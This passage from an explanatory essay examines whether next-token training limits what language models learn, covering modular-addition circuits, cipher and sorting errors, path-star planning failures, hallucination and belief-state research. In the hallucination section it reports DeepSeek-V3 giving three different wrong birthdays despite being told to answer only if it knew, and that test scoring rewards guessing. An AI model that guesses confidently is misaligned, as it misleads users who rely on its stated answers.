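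The method they found treats addition as rotation. The numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, about 3.2 degrees apart, so 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2. Adding the angles gives 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. The full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113.

The network doesn't handle the angles directly. Its first set of weights turns each number into sines and cosines, and its middle layers combine them using an identity from school trigonometry:

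cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A matching identity gives the sine. The value *w* sets the spacing between consecutive numbers on the circle. The last set of weights then gives every candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct answer, because only then is the angle zero or a whole number of turns.

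A single circle with steps of 3.2 degrees would not work well, because the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998, almost as much as 17. The network solves this by using five circles with bigger steps. The *k*th circle takes *k* full turns to go through the 113 numbers, and the values of *k* that the network settled on were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With all the circles weighted equally, for simplicity, the scores for 70 + 60 are:

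| *k* | Score for 17 | Score for 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 |

Every circle gives 17 the maximum score, but the score for 18 varies from circle to circle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which analyses simpler two-layer networks, describes a similar process as a majority vote.

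Nanda and colleagues support this account with several kinds of evidence. Activity throughout the network rises and falls regularly as the input numbers increase, as one would expect from sines and cosines. The trigonometric formulas accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in activity along the directions that the output weights read from. In the middle layer, 433 of the 512 units mostly followed a formula based on just one of the five circles.

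They then tested the network by removing parts of its output. Its loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but it did slightly better when they removed everything else, as if the rest were noise. In another test, they deleted the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines for the five circles, and the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27. Giving every answer equal probability would do better, with a loss of 4.73. The network therefore depends almost entirely on the trigonometric information.

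Nanda and colleagues also used this knowledge to examine earlier stages of training. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network could get the training pairs right without the five frequencies, because it had memorised the answers. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing those frequencies did more and more damage, so the network was coming to rely on them. Its ordinary loss barely changed during this time on either the training pairs or the unseen ones, so someone who watched only the loss would not have noticed that one mechanism was replacing another.

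The network made the switch because of weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks the weights. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours it once both give a low loss. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks in these experiments never learned the general method. Some researchers think grokking can happen without any such explicit pressure. Barez and colleagues describe later work that explains grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits. This explanation correctly predicted that a network could also lose the general method after learning it.

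Later studies suggest that the link between objective and mechanism is even looser. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts experiments in which researchers changed the training settings and got a different circuit for the same task. They named the two circuits "clock" and "pizza", and sometimes found both in one network. The paper itself argues that a more abstract algorithm unites them. There is also evidence that different objectives can lead to a similar method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise, learned modular addition from pictures of numbers and used the same trigonometric identities.

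Together these results refute the general claim that a network trained to predict a token can learn only which tokens follow which. A table of the training pairs would not contain the answers to the other 70 per cent of pairs. But modular addition is an exact rule, and ordinary text is much messier. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more circuits, and more complicated ones, and their analysis took a lot of manual work. Their result makes it reasonable to look for general methods in a language model, but we can't predict from it which ones researchers will find.

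### Does good prediction require understanding?

Ilya Sutskever thinks that good prediction requires understanding, which is a stronger claim than that the objective leaves understanding possible. In a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia in March 2023, published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he gave the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal. To predict the next word, a reader has to work out who did it. Sutskever concluded that a network that gets better at predicting such words must be getting better at understanding the story.

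The example rests on an idea about compression. A good predictor can store a text in less space by giving likely words short codes and surprising words long ones. Sutskever reasons that a network can compress text very well only by discovering what produced it. He calls text "a projection of the world", and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. As evidence, he describes an early OpenAI network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether the review was positive or negative, although nobody had trained it to do so.

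Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar example in *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A student asks an experienced physics professor a question, and the professor thinks before answering. A transcript records only the question and the answer. To predict the answer, an AI has to predict the professor's silent reasoning, which depends on what the professor knows about physics and how they understood the question. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI that could predict an answer the first time it ever appeared would have to be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

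The requirement that the answer be new matters because it excludes Blockhead. If the same exchange were already in the training data, the AI could just repeat it.

Yudkowsky has also argued that prediction can be harder than writing, which is why he describes GPT models as predictors and not imitators. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply. A system that reads the list from left to right sees each product first, so to predict the primes it would have to factorise, which is far harder. This is a good answer to people who assume that a model trained on human writing cannot become better than humans. Sutskever gave Patel a different answer, which was to ask a capable model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists, and let it extrapolate from the people it has read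 about.

These examples show that understanding would lower the loss, but not that training will produce it. Suppose the detective novel has ten suspects. A network that gives each an equal probability has a loss of 2.30 on the criminal's name, and one that has solved the mystery and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Another network might ignore the clues, learn that in novels like this the criminal is usually a helpful minor character, and give that character a probability of 0.4. If that character is the criminal, the loss is 0.92, which is almost two-thirds of the improvement that solving the mystery would bring.

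Solving the mystery also does little to reduce the loss. If the novel has 100,000 tokens, predicting the name perfectly instead of guessing lowers the average loss by only 0.00002 per token. The same ability might help with many other sentences and books, so the total benefit could be much larger. But the network could learn thousands of other things instead, most of them easier.

In the example of the list of primes, a network that cannot factorise can still learn that digits come next and give each of the ten a probability of 0.1. Its loss is then about 2.30 per digit, and training may never lower it further. Yudkowsky is right that the task of predicting text has no ceiling at the human level, but a hard task doesn't guarantee a capable learner. The argument about the physics professor has the same weakness. It assumes an AI that already predicts new answers correctly, but people disagree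 about whether next-token training produces one.

The network trained on modular addition gives some support to both sides. It could have learned a general method that would have greatly lowered its loss on new pairs, but without pressure towards smaller weights it never did. However, when Nanda and colleagues gave networks enough training pairs, training and test loss fell together. A language model is trained on an enormous variety of text, so memorising will help it little, and the pressure to find general rules may be much stronger than in a small experiment. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding problems show that a network can still fail to learn a solution it is capable of using.

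In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever complained that models generalise much worse than people. This suggests that a low loss on the training text is a poor measure of how much a model has understood. It doesn't contradict what he said in 2023, since a model could understand some of what it reads and still generalise badly.

### Where the analogies stop

The comparison with evolution has a similar limit. Selection for survival and reproduction produced people who can do mathematics, so a simple objective can lead to abilities that aren't part of it. But the same selection also produced bacteria, which can't do mathematics, so knowing that a creature evolved isn't enough to tell whether it has that ability.

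Alexander's comparison with the brain is closer, but it has the same problem. Even if predictive coding is the right theory of how people learn, we know that people can plan because we have seen them book flights and build bridges, not because of that theory. The network that adds modulo 113 also learned by predicting a token, and it cannot plan.

The comparisons refute the claim that a next-token predictor cannot plan or have a world model, but they give no reason to believe that any particular model does either. Researchers can test Alexander's prediction that the inside of an AI "probably" looks like a world model. They have looked for a board position inside a network trained on Othello moves, and for a rhyme that Claude prepares before it begins a line of verse.

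## The case that the objective shapes abilities without ruling them out

A third group of researchers starts from the training objective and works out which abilities it should make easy or hard to learn. They agree with the critics that the objective matters, and with Alexander that it doesn't settle what a model can do. They make testable predictions, for example that a model will make more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text.

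### Predicting errors from the training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicts which abilities a language model is likely to have from the problem that shaped it. The paper calls this the teleological approach, from the Greek word for a goal. The same method can be applied to animals. Clark's nutcracker is a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, while the related scrub jays depend much less on stored seeds. This alone would lead one to expect nutcrackers to have the better spatial memory, and in tests they do.

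The method is most useful when a system now does something other than what shaped it. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, and some biologists think this is why people, who walk on two, get lower back pain. Language models are in a similar position. Pretraining shapes them to predict Internet text, and people then use them to do arithmetic or sort lists. McCoy and colleagues expected to find traces of the original task in this other work, and they call these traces "embers of autoregression". They made three predictions:

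- A model will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text than when it is an unlikely one.
- A model will do better at tasks that are common in Internet text than at equally simple tasks that are rare.
- A model will sometimes do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this effect will be weaker.

All three are comparisons. McCoy and colleagues predict that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and they say they are not claiming that models can't do the harder ones.

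The first prediction is surprising for tasks that have only one right answer. Take a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Decoding "bjy" is a mechanical job, and it shouldn't matter whether "owl" makes sense in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues explain why it might matter anyway, using Bayes' rule:

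P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the candidate is as a piece of text. For someone who decodes perfectly, the first factor is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. But a network's estimates rarely rule out every wrong answer. Suppose the correct sentence ends with the odd phrase "a bridge of their owl". A model might estimate that the coded message fits "owl" 20 times better than "own", but also that "own" is 1,000 times more likely at the end of that sentence. The product favours "own" by 50 to 1, and the model gets the answer wrong. McCoy and colleagues expect a language model to behave as if it computed these two factors separately, but they don't claim that it does.

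### Likely and unlikely answers

The 2023 paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The PNAS version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), adds Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and covers 11 tasks.

To vary how likely the answers were, McCoy and colleagues began with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then replaced some of the words with unlikely ones that kept the sentence grammatical, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled all the words except the first and last to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Each model had to produce these sentences from a scrambled or coded version. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply as the sentences became less likely:

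| Task | Accuracy on ordinary sentences | Accuracy on shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Someone who can reverse the words of a sensible sentence can also reverse a nonsensical one, since the procedure is the same. In this task, an unlikely answer also means an unlikely input, so the two effects are hard to separate. After further experiments, McCoy and colleagues concluded that the likelihood of the answer was probably what mattered.

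The cipher and Pig Latin tasks depend on individual letters, but language models read tokens. This could explain why the tasks are hard, but not why accuracy depends on how likely the sentence is. McCoy and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on spelling 1,000 words, and both got more than 99 per cent right.

The wrong answers are even better evidence. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and changed one word in each to a similar but implausible one, so they could predict which mistake a model would make. GPT-4 wrote "others" when the correct answer mentioned collaborating with "otters", and "big" when it mentioned a "beige responsibility". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more plausible sentence more often than the correct one. We would not expect a model that was merely bad at ciphers to make this kind of mistake so often.

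Models also tend to count more accurately when the answer is a number that is common in text. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one example, but it also answered 30, a much more common number, when there were 29. When the models counted words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten.

### Common and rare tasks

Of the 25 possible shift ciphers, the one with a shift of 13 is the most common on the Internet, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers. A shift of 1 is an obvious choice for explaining how such ciphers work, and a shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these three shifts, but less than 3 per cent with each of the other 22.

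With a shift of 13, GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 single-character changes away from the correct sentence. With the rarer shift of 10, they were 68.4 changes away, and many were famous quotations. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. We would expect this from Bayes' rule if the model could extract almost nothing from the coded message, because it would then have to rely mostly on which sentences are likely.

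McCoy and colleagues used sorting to test whether the rare tasks are simply harder. GPT-4 put 80 per cent of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which Internet text mentions about 150 times less often. Sorting backwards does not seem to be harder in itself, because GPT-4 sorted 82 per cent of number lists correctly in one direction and 80 per cent in the other, and ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers. In another test, GPT-4 had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special meaning. The two sets of problems were matched to have the same answers, but GPT-4 got 44 per cent of the first set right and none of the second.

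The likelihood of the input mattered much less, as predicted. The main exception was the task of giving public figures' birthdays. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so it has to have been in the model's training data, which will contain more about famous people.

These results give some support to the view that language models rely on surface statistics. A network that had learned the general method for shift ciphers, as the network trained by Nanda and colleagues did for addition, would handle a shift of 12 as well as a shift of 13. GPT-4 apparently had not learned this method, or could not use it when asked for an immediate answer. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it may have had a more general method, though it was also more accurate at 13.

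But surface statistics alone can't explain how GPT-4 reversed 53 per cent of the shuffled sentences. The correct answers were strings of words that nobody would write, and statistics about which words usually follow which would have favoured a different order. GPT-4 must have had some way of reversing words that worked even on nonsense, along with a bias towards likely text that often interfered with it. This is hard to reconcile with premise 3, the claim that a predictor computes only which tokens tend to follow which.

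It is also unclear how much of this is due to predicting the next token in particular. McCoy and colleagues think that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how likely an answer is, and that any system that learns statistically would be better at tasks it has seen more often. A model trained to fill in missing words might therefore make the same mistakes. The experiments show that what a model learned to predict affects its performance on other tasks, but they don't isolate the effect of predicting from left to right.

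### A path-finding problem

In McCoy and colleagues' tests, a model may fail because it has seen too few examples. But Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a problem that models fail to learn even after seeing 200,000 examples, and the cause seems to be how next-token training works.

The problem uses a path-star graph, in which several paths lead out from one central point and never meet again. Here is a small one with three paths:

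```
        40 → 5  → 33  (goal)
      ↗
   12 → 8  → 71 → 26
      ↘
        19 → 64 → 90
```

The model receives the graph as a list of connections in random order, not as a picture. The list (71→26, 12→19, 5→33 and so on) is followed by the start (12) and the goal (33), and the model has to write out the path 12, 40, 5, 33. The numbers are only labels and change from graph to graph, so the model has to learn a method for finding the path.

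Someone working forwards from 12 has to explore up to three paths to see which one reaches 33. Working backwards is much easier, because the only connection into 33 comes from 5, and the only one into 5 comes from 40. The model could work this out internally, then write the path in the right order.

### The Clever Hans cheat

In normal training, the model sees the true earlier nodes when it predicts each new one. This makes every node after the first very easy:

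| Node to predict | What the model has seen of the answer | How to find the node |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | Choose between three connections, by working back from the goal |
| 5 | 12, 40 | Look up the only connection that leaves 40 |
| 33 | 12, 40, 5 | Look up the only connection that leaves 5 |

The model can predict 5 and 33 by finding the previous node in the list and copying the node that follows it, without using the path's destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse in the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans was responding to involuntary cues from his trainer, and he got the answers wrong when the trainer was absent. Similarly, the model relies on the part of the answer it is given during training, which it doesn't have when it must write the path itself.

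The cheat also removes most of the loss, even though the model has not learned to find a path. With 100 possible labels, a model that has learned nothing has a loss of 4.61 on each node, or 13.8 in total on the three nodes after the start. A model that uses the cheat and guesses among the three possible first nodes has a loss of 1.10 on the first node and zero on the others, a reduction of 92 per cent.

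The remaining 8 per cent should still train the model to use the real method, but Bachmann and Nagarajan explain why it may not be enough. Working backwards takes several steps, and the model has to find the right operation for each one. Suppose there are ten possible operations for each of five steps. If the model got feedback after every step, it could find the operations one at a time, in at most 50 attempts. But once the model predicts the later nodes by cheating, the only feedback comes from the first node, which is usually wrong unless all five operations are right. There are 100,000 possible combinations, and getting four of the five right brings almost no reward.

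In general, with |*C*| possible operations and *l* steps, the model has to search |*C*|^*l* combinations. This result rests on assumptions that may not hold. In a path-star graph, for example, every step uses the same operation, finding the node before the current one. A network that tended to repeat one operation would have only |*C*| possibilities to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge such exceptions and describe their case as conceptual and empirical, not as a formal proof.

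### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large (a larger transformer pretrained on text), and Mamba, which has a different design. They kept training until the models got the training examples right, and they trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data in case they improved late, as models have on modular addition. They then tested the models on new graphs of the same shape.

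The table gives the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 Large and Mamba solved. "Guessing" is what a model would score by choosing a path at random and following it to the end. The last four columns show the results with two changes to the training. The number of nodes includes the centre.

| Graph | Guessing | GPT-2 Large, normal | Mamba, normal | GPT-2 Large, all nodes at once | Mamba, all nodes at once | GPT-2 Large, reversed | Mamba, reversed |
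|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 96.2 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With normal training, neither the transformer nor Mamba did better than guessing. Mamba has a different architecture, so the transformer's design can't be the whole explanation.

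To check that the models were using the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first node. In the graph above, this would be like starting the answer with 12, 8 even though the goal is 33. A model that was looking for the goal might be expected to detect the error. The models instead followed that path to its end more than 95 per cent of the time, so they had learned to follow a path without learning to choose the right one. The exception was graphs with 20 paths, where they had trouble learning even the training examples.

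This failure also differs from errors that build up over a long answer. The models usually went wrong at the first step and made very few mistakes after that.

### Two ways to repair the training

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried to fix this failure by replacing the true earlier nodes with a meaningless placeholder during training, so the model had to predict the whole path at once from the list of connections. This is a form of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several future tokens instead of only the next one. It worked very well for GPT-2 Large on some graphs but failed on the longest and most crowded ones. Mamba did not learn any of them, and the small transformer learned only the simplest. Without the earlier nodes to rely on, most of the models couldn't fit even the training examples.

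Where the method worked, GPT-2 Large seems to have learned the backward solution on its own. On graphs with five paths, it became accurate on the later nodes before the earlier ones. Since the true nodes were never in its input, it must have computed the later part of the path internally before it could predict the first node correctly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a substantial kind of lookahead.

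The other fix is to reverse the answer, so that the model has to write 33, 5, 40, 12. Each node then follows from the one before it, so the model has no choice to make. With this change, almost every model learned almost every graph.

The reversed version still uses next-token prediction, and the model still receives the true earlier nodes in training, so it is misleading to say that next-token predictors can't learn to find these paths. Whether they learn depends on the order of information in the training text. When a decision comes before the reasons for it, and the rest of the text is easy to continue once the decision is known, next-token training may not teach the model how to make the decision.

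The experiment also shows a limit to Boris the Brave's observation that training shapes the calculations at each token to help with all the later ones. Training can only do this if the earlier calculations help predict the later tokens. Working out the whole path at 12 would not help the model predict 5, because 40 will be in the context by then and the model can look up the answer.

### Later work on the path-finding problem

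*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reproduces the earlier results on path-star graphs, where next-token training fails and multi-token training succeeds. It then tests the cause of the failure by replacing the star with a binary tree. The path in a tree keeps branching, so the previous node no longer determines the next one and the cheat doesn't work. A model trained on the next token then begins to learn to plan, although multi-token training still gives better results. This supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation but narrows their conclusion, because next-token training can teach some planning when there is no easy shortcut.

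Removing the shortcut isn't always enough. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that the first node after the centre remains particularly hard to learn even when a model is trained to predict only that node and never sees the rest of the answer. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) uses a similar version of the problem and points out that it prevents a model from using the rest of the path as a scratchpad. A model seems to need the later nodes as targets, because it learns the intermediate steps from them, but it must not be able to predict those nodes by copying.

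Another solution is to change the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* describes inserting a subgoal, a node from further along the path, before the model writes the path. The subgoal is never the first node after the centre, since that would give away the answer. After further training on such examples, a pretrained model could solve graphs with two paths of ten nodes by generating its own subgoals and following them. The experiment shows that a model can learn to look ahead if its training text gives a later step in advance.

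*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) calls the path-star problem an extreme case and notes that some other transformer designs can solve it. It also reports that most researchers have used multi-token prediction to make models write faster, and that one design that predicts several tokens in parallel improved what models wrote, but mostly in coding tasks.

Multi-token training can also make models worse at predicting the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found a significant decline with all three of the multi-token methods it compared. The paper suggests that these models may learn information useful only for predicting a short way ahead. Multi-token training is therefore a promising remedy for one kind of failure, but it is not guaranteed to make a model better at planning in general.

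### Does ordinary writing have the same problem?

Bachmann and Nagarajan think that stories could cause the same difficulty. They imagine a novel in which Bob betrays his friend Alex. Bob later turns out to be a double agent who was ordered to attack Alex and failed on purpose. The author must have decided this before writing the betrayal. But a model in training is given the betrayal and Bob's confession before it has to predict how the plot is resolved, so it can predict the resolution without learning how to prepare for it. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a model trained on many such novels would write arbitrary twists and then make up explanations for them.

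*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to simpler creative tasks. In one, a model has to name two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose a parent first and then pick two of its children, even though the parent comes last in the text. But during training the model sees the first child when it predicts the second, so it can learn which children go together without learning to choose a parent in advance. The paper argues that next-token training is therefore a poor way to learn a hidden plan for the whole answer.

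Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text, and their account of stories is speculation that would be difficult to test. There are also reasons to expect ordinary text to be more helpful than a path-star graph. The last word rarely determines completely how a story continues, so a model can't remove nearly all of the loss by copying. Writers also leave clues, discuss their plans and write outlines, which give a model information about how the parts fit together. Experiments on real language models are needed to find out whether this is enough for a model to learn to prepare a rhyme before it writes the line.

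### Facts that appear only once

A different kind of error comes from facts that have no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads to hallucinations, or plausible false statements, even if everything in the training text is true. For example, if many people's birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model can't tell which of the 365 possible dates is right for those people. It could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know", but then it would be bad at predicting text in which people do give birthdays. A well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things are true in its training text, will spread its probability over many dates, nearly all of them wrong. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a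 base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This is a special case of a more general result, that a model produces false statements at least about twice as often as it would misclassify statements in a test where half are true and half are false. That result assumes that the model is well calibrated and that there are far more possible false statements than true ones. It doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time, so it applies to any model that learns to match the distribution of text and meets these assumptions.

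### What scale and post-training change

On path-star graphs, GPT-2 Large did no better than the small transformer with normal training, even though it was much bigger and had already learned from ordinary text. Its size did seem to help when both models were trained to predict all the nodes at once, since it solved several graphs that the small model couldn't. But GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, and Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test larger models. They note that a model might solve the problem if it had seen similar ones worked out step by step. Such a model could write the path backwards in its reasoning, then copy it out in the right order.

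A second study of ciphers and word lists provides better evidence about post-training. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. If the earlier errors came from next-word prediction, one might expect this extra training to reduce them.

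How common a task is affected o1 less than it affected earlier models. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on the rare versions of tasks as on the common ones. But its scores were so high that they could have hidden a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also did better on ciphers with a shift of 13 than on those with a shift of 12, except when the answers were very likely sentences. When forming acronyms, o1 used far more tokens for the second letter of each word than for the first, though its accuracy was almost the same (99.9 per cent compared with 100 per cent).

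The effect of the answer's likelihood was more persistent. On the cipher with a shift of 13, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. It did almost as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 did on the most likely, but the gap between the two was no smaller than GPT-4's. In all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the likelihood of the answer, o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

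McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could come from the chain of thought, since the model still has to generate it as text, or from a preference for lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. One remedy would be to let the model run code, which can shift letters whether or not they form a likely sentence. OpenAI has not published all the details of how it trained o1, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show how large the effects are in the more capable models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers would probably need harder tasks again to measure them.

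Post-training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know something, and several methods have reduced the number of false statements that models make. But Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They recommend changing how the main tests are scored so that a model no longer does better by guessing than by admitting that it is unsure.

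## Does predicting sequences produce a model of the world?

GPT-4's mistakes with ciphers show that it favoured likely text, but they don't show what it represented internally while it worked. A world model would be a clear counterexample to premise 3, the claim that a predictor computes only which tokens tend to follow which. Researchers have looked for one in networks trained on board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits, and in language models. Their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because they apply different tests for a world model:

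- A probe can read it out. For example, the probe recovers the position of every disc on a board from the network's internal activity.
- The network uses it. If researchers change the represented position, the output changes to match.
- It is coherent. Everything the network produces fits the same world, so two routes to one street corner leave the same possible turns.
- It carries over. The network draws on it when it learns a new task about the same world.

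A representation can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a network might have and use an accurate map of each neighbourhood even though the maps don't fit together.

### Why prediction rewards tracking hidden states

Suppose a diary records each day as sunny or rainy. The weather alternates between dry spells and wet spells, but the diary doesn't record the spells. In a dry spell 90 per cent of days are sunny, and in a wet spell only 10 per cent are. Each day there is an 80 per cent chance that the current spell will continue the next day.

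A predictor begins by giving each kind of spell a probability of 0.5. If the first day is sunny, the probability that it belonged to a dry spell rises to 0.9. The spell may change overnight, so the probability of a dry spell on the second day is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The probability of sun is then 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.69. The same steps give the other rows:

| Diary so far | Probability of a dry spell the next day | Probability of sun the next day |
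|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| sun | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| sun, sun | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| rain, sun | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| sun, rain | 0.34 | 0.38 |

A predictor that used only how often sun follows sun would give sun a probability of 0.69 after both "sun, sun" and "rain, sun", and its average loss would be higher than the best predictor's. The best predictor has to keep an estimate of something that never appears in the text.

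This estimate, a probability for each hidden state, is called a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule for updating it after a token *x*:

η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief state and η′ is the new one. The table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of writing *x* and moving from each hidden state to each other one. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the diary, "sun" turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26).

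A good predictor may also need to keep information that makes no difference to the next token. Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that produces 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. Suppose a predictor starts reading at an unknown point. After "01" the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true after "10". But if the next digit is 0 in both cases, the digit after that must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that treated "01" and "10" as the same could not tell which of these digits comes next.

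A recurrent network, which carries a limited memory forward from token to token, provably has to keep such distinctions to predict as well as possible. It is less clear whether transformers have to, because they can look back at the earlier tokens, so we need experiments to find out whether they keep the distinctions anyway.

### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this process, an ideal predictor's beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle and found the same fractal.

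The pattern emerged gradually during training. A linear map fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the linear map alone did not produce the pattern.

A second process generates two random binary digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between the belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (0.31). If the network tracked only those probabilities, it should have represented states with the same probabilities alike. The information about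 belief states was spread over several layers, and the last layer, which only has to produce the next token, did not represent it well.

This gives a precise form to Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires understanding what produced the text, but only for processes with at most five hidden states. The experiments also cover only the first test, since Shai and colleagues did not check whether the networks use these representations to update their beliefs. Ordinary language would have far more possible states than a network could represent separately, so the network would have to compress them and lose some distinctions.

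### A board learned from lists of moves

The best-known experiment uses Othello, a game with a much larger set of states. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the current colours of the discs to know which moves are legal, and a disc may change colour many times during a game.

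In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model received no rules and no information about the board, including which squares were next to each other. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 80 per cent of a collection of 140,000 championship games.

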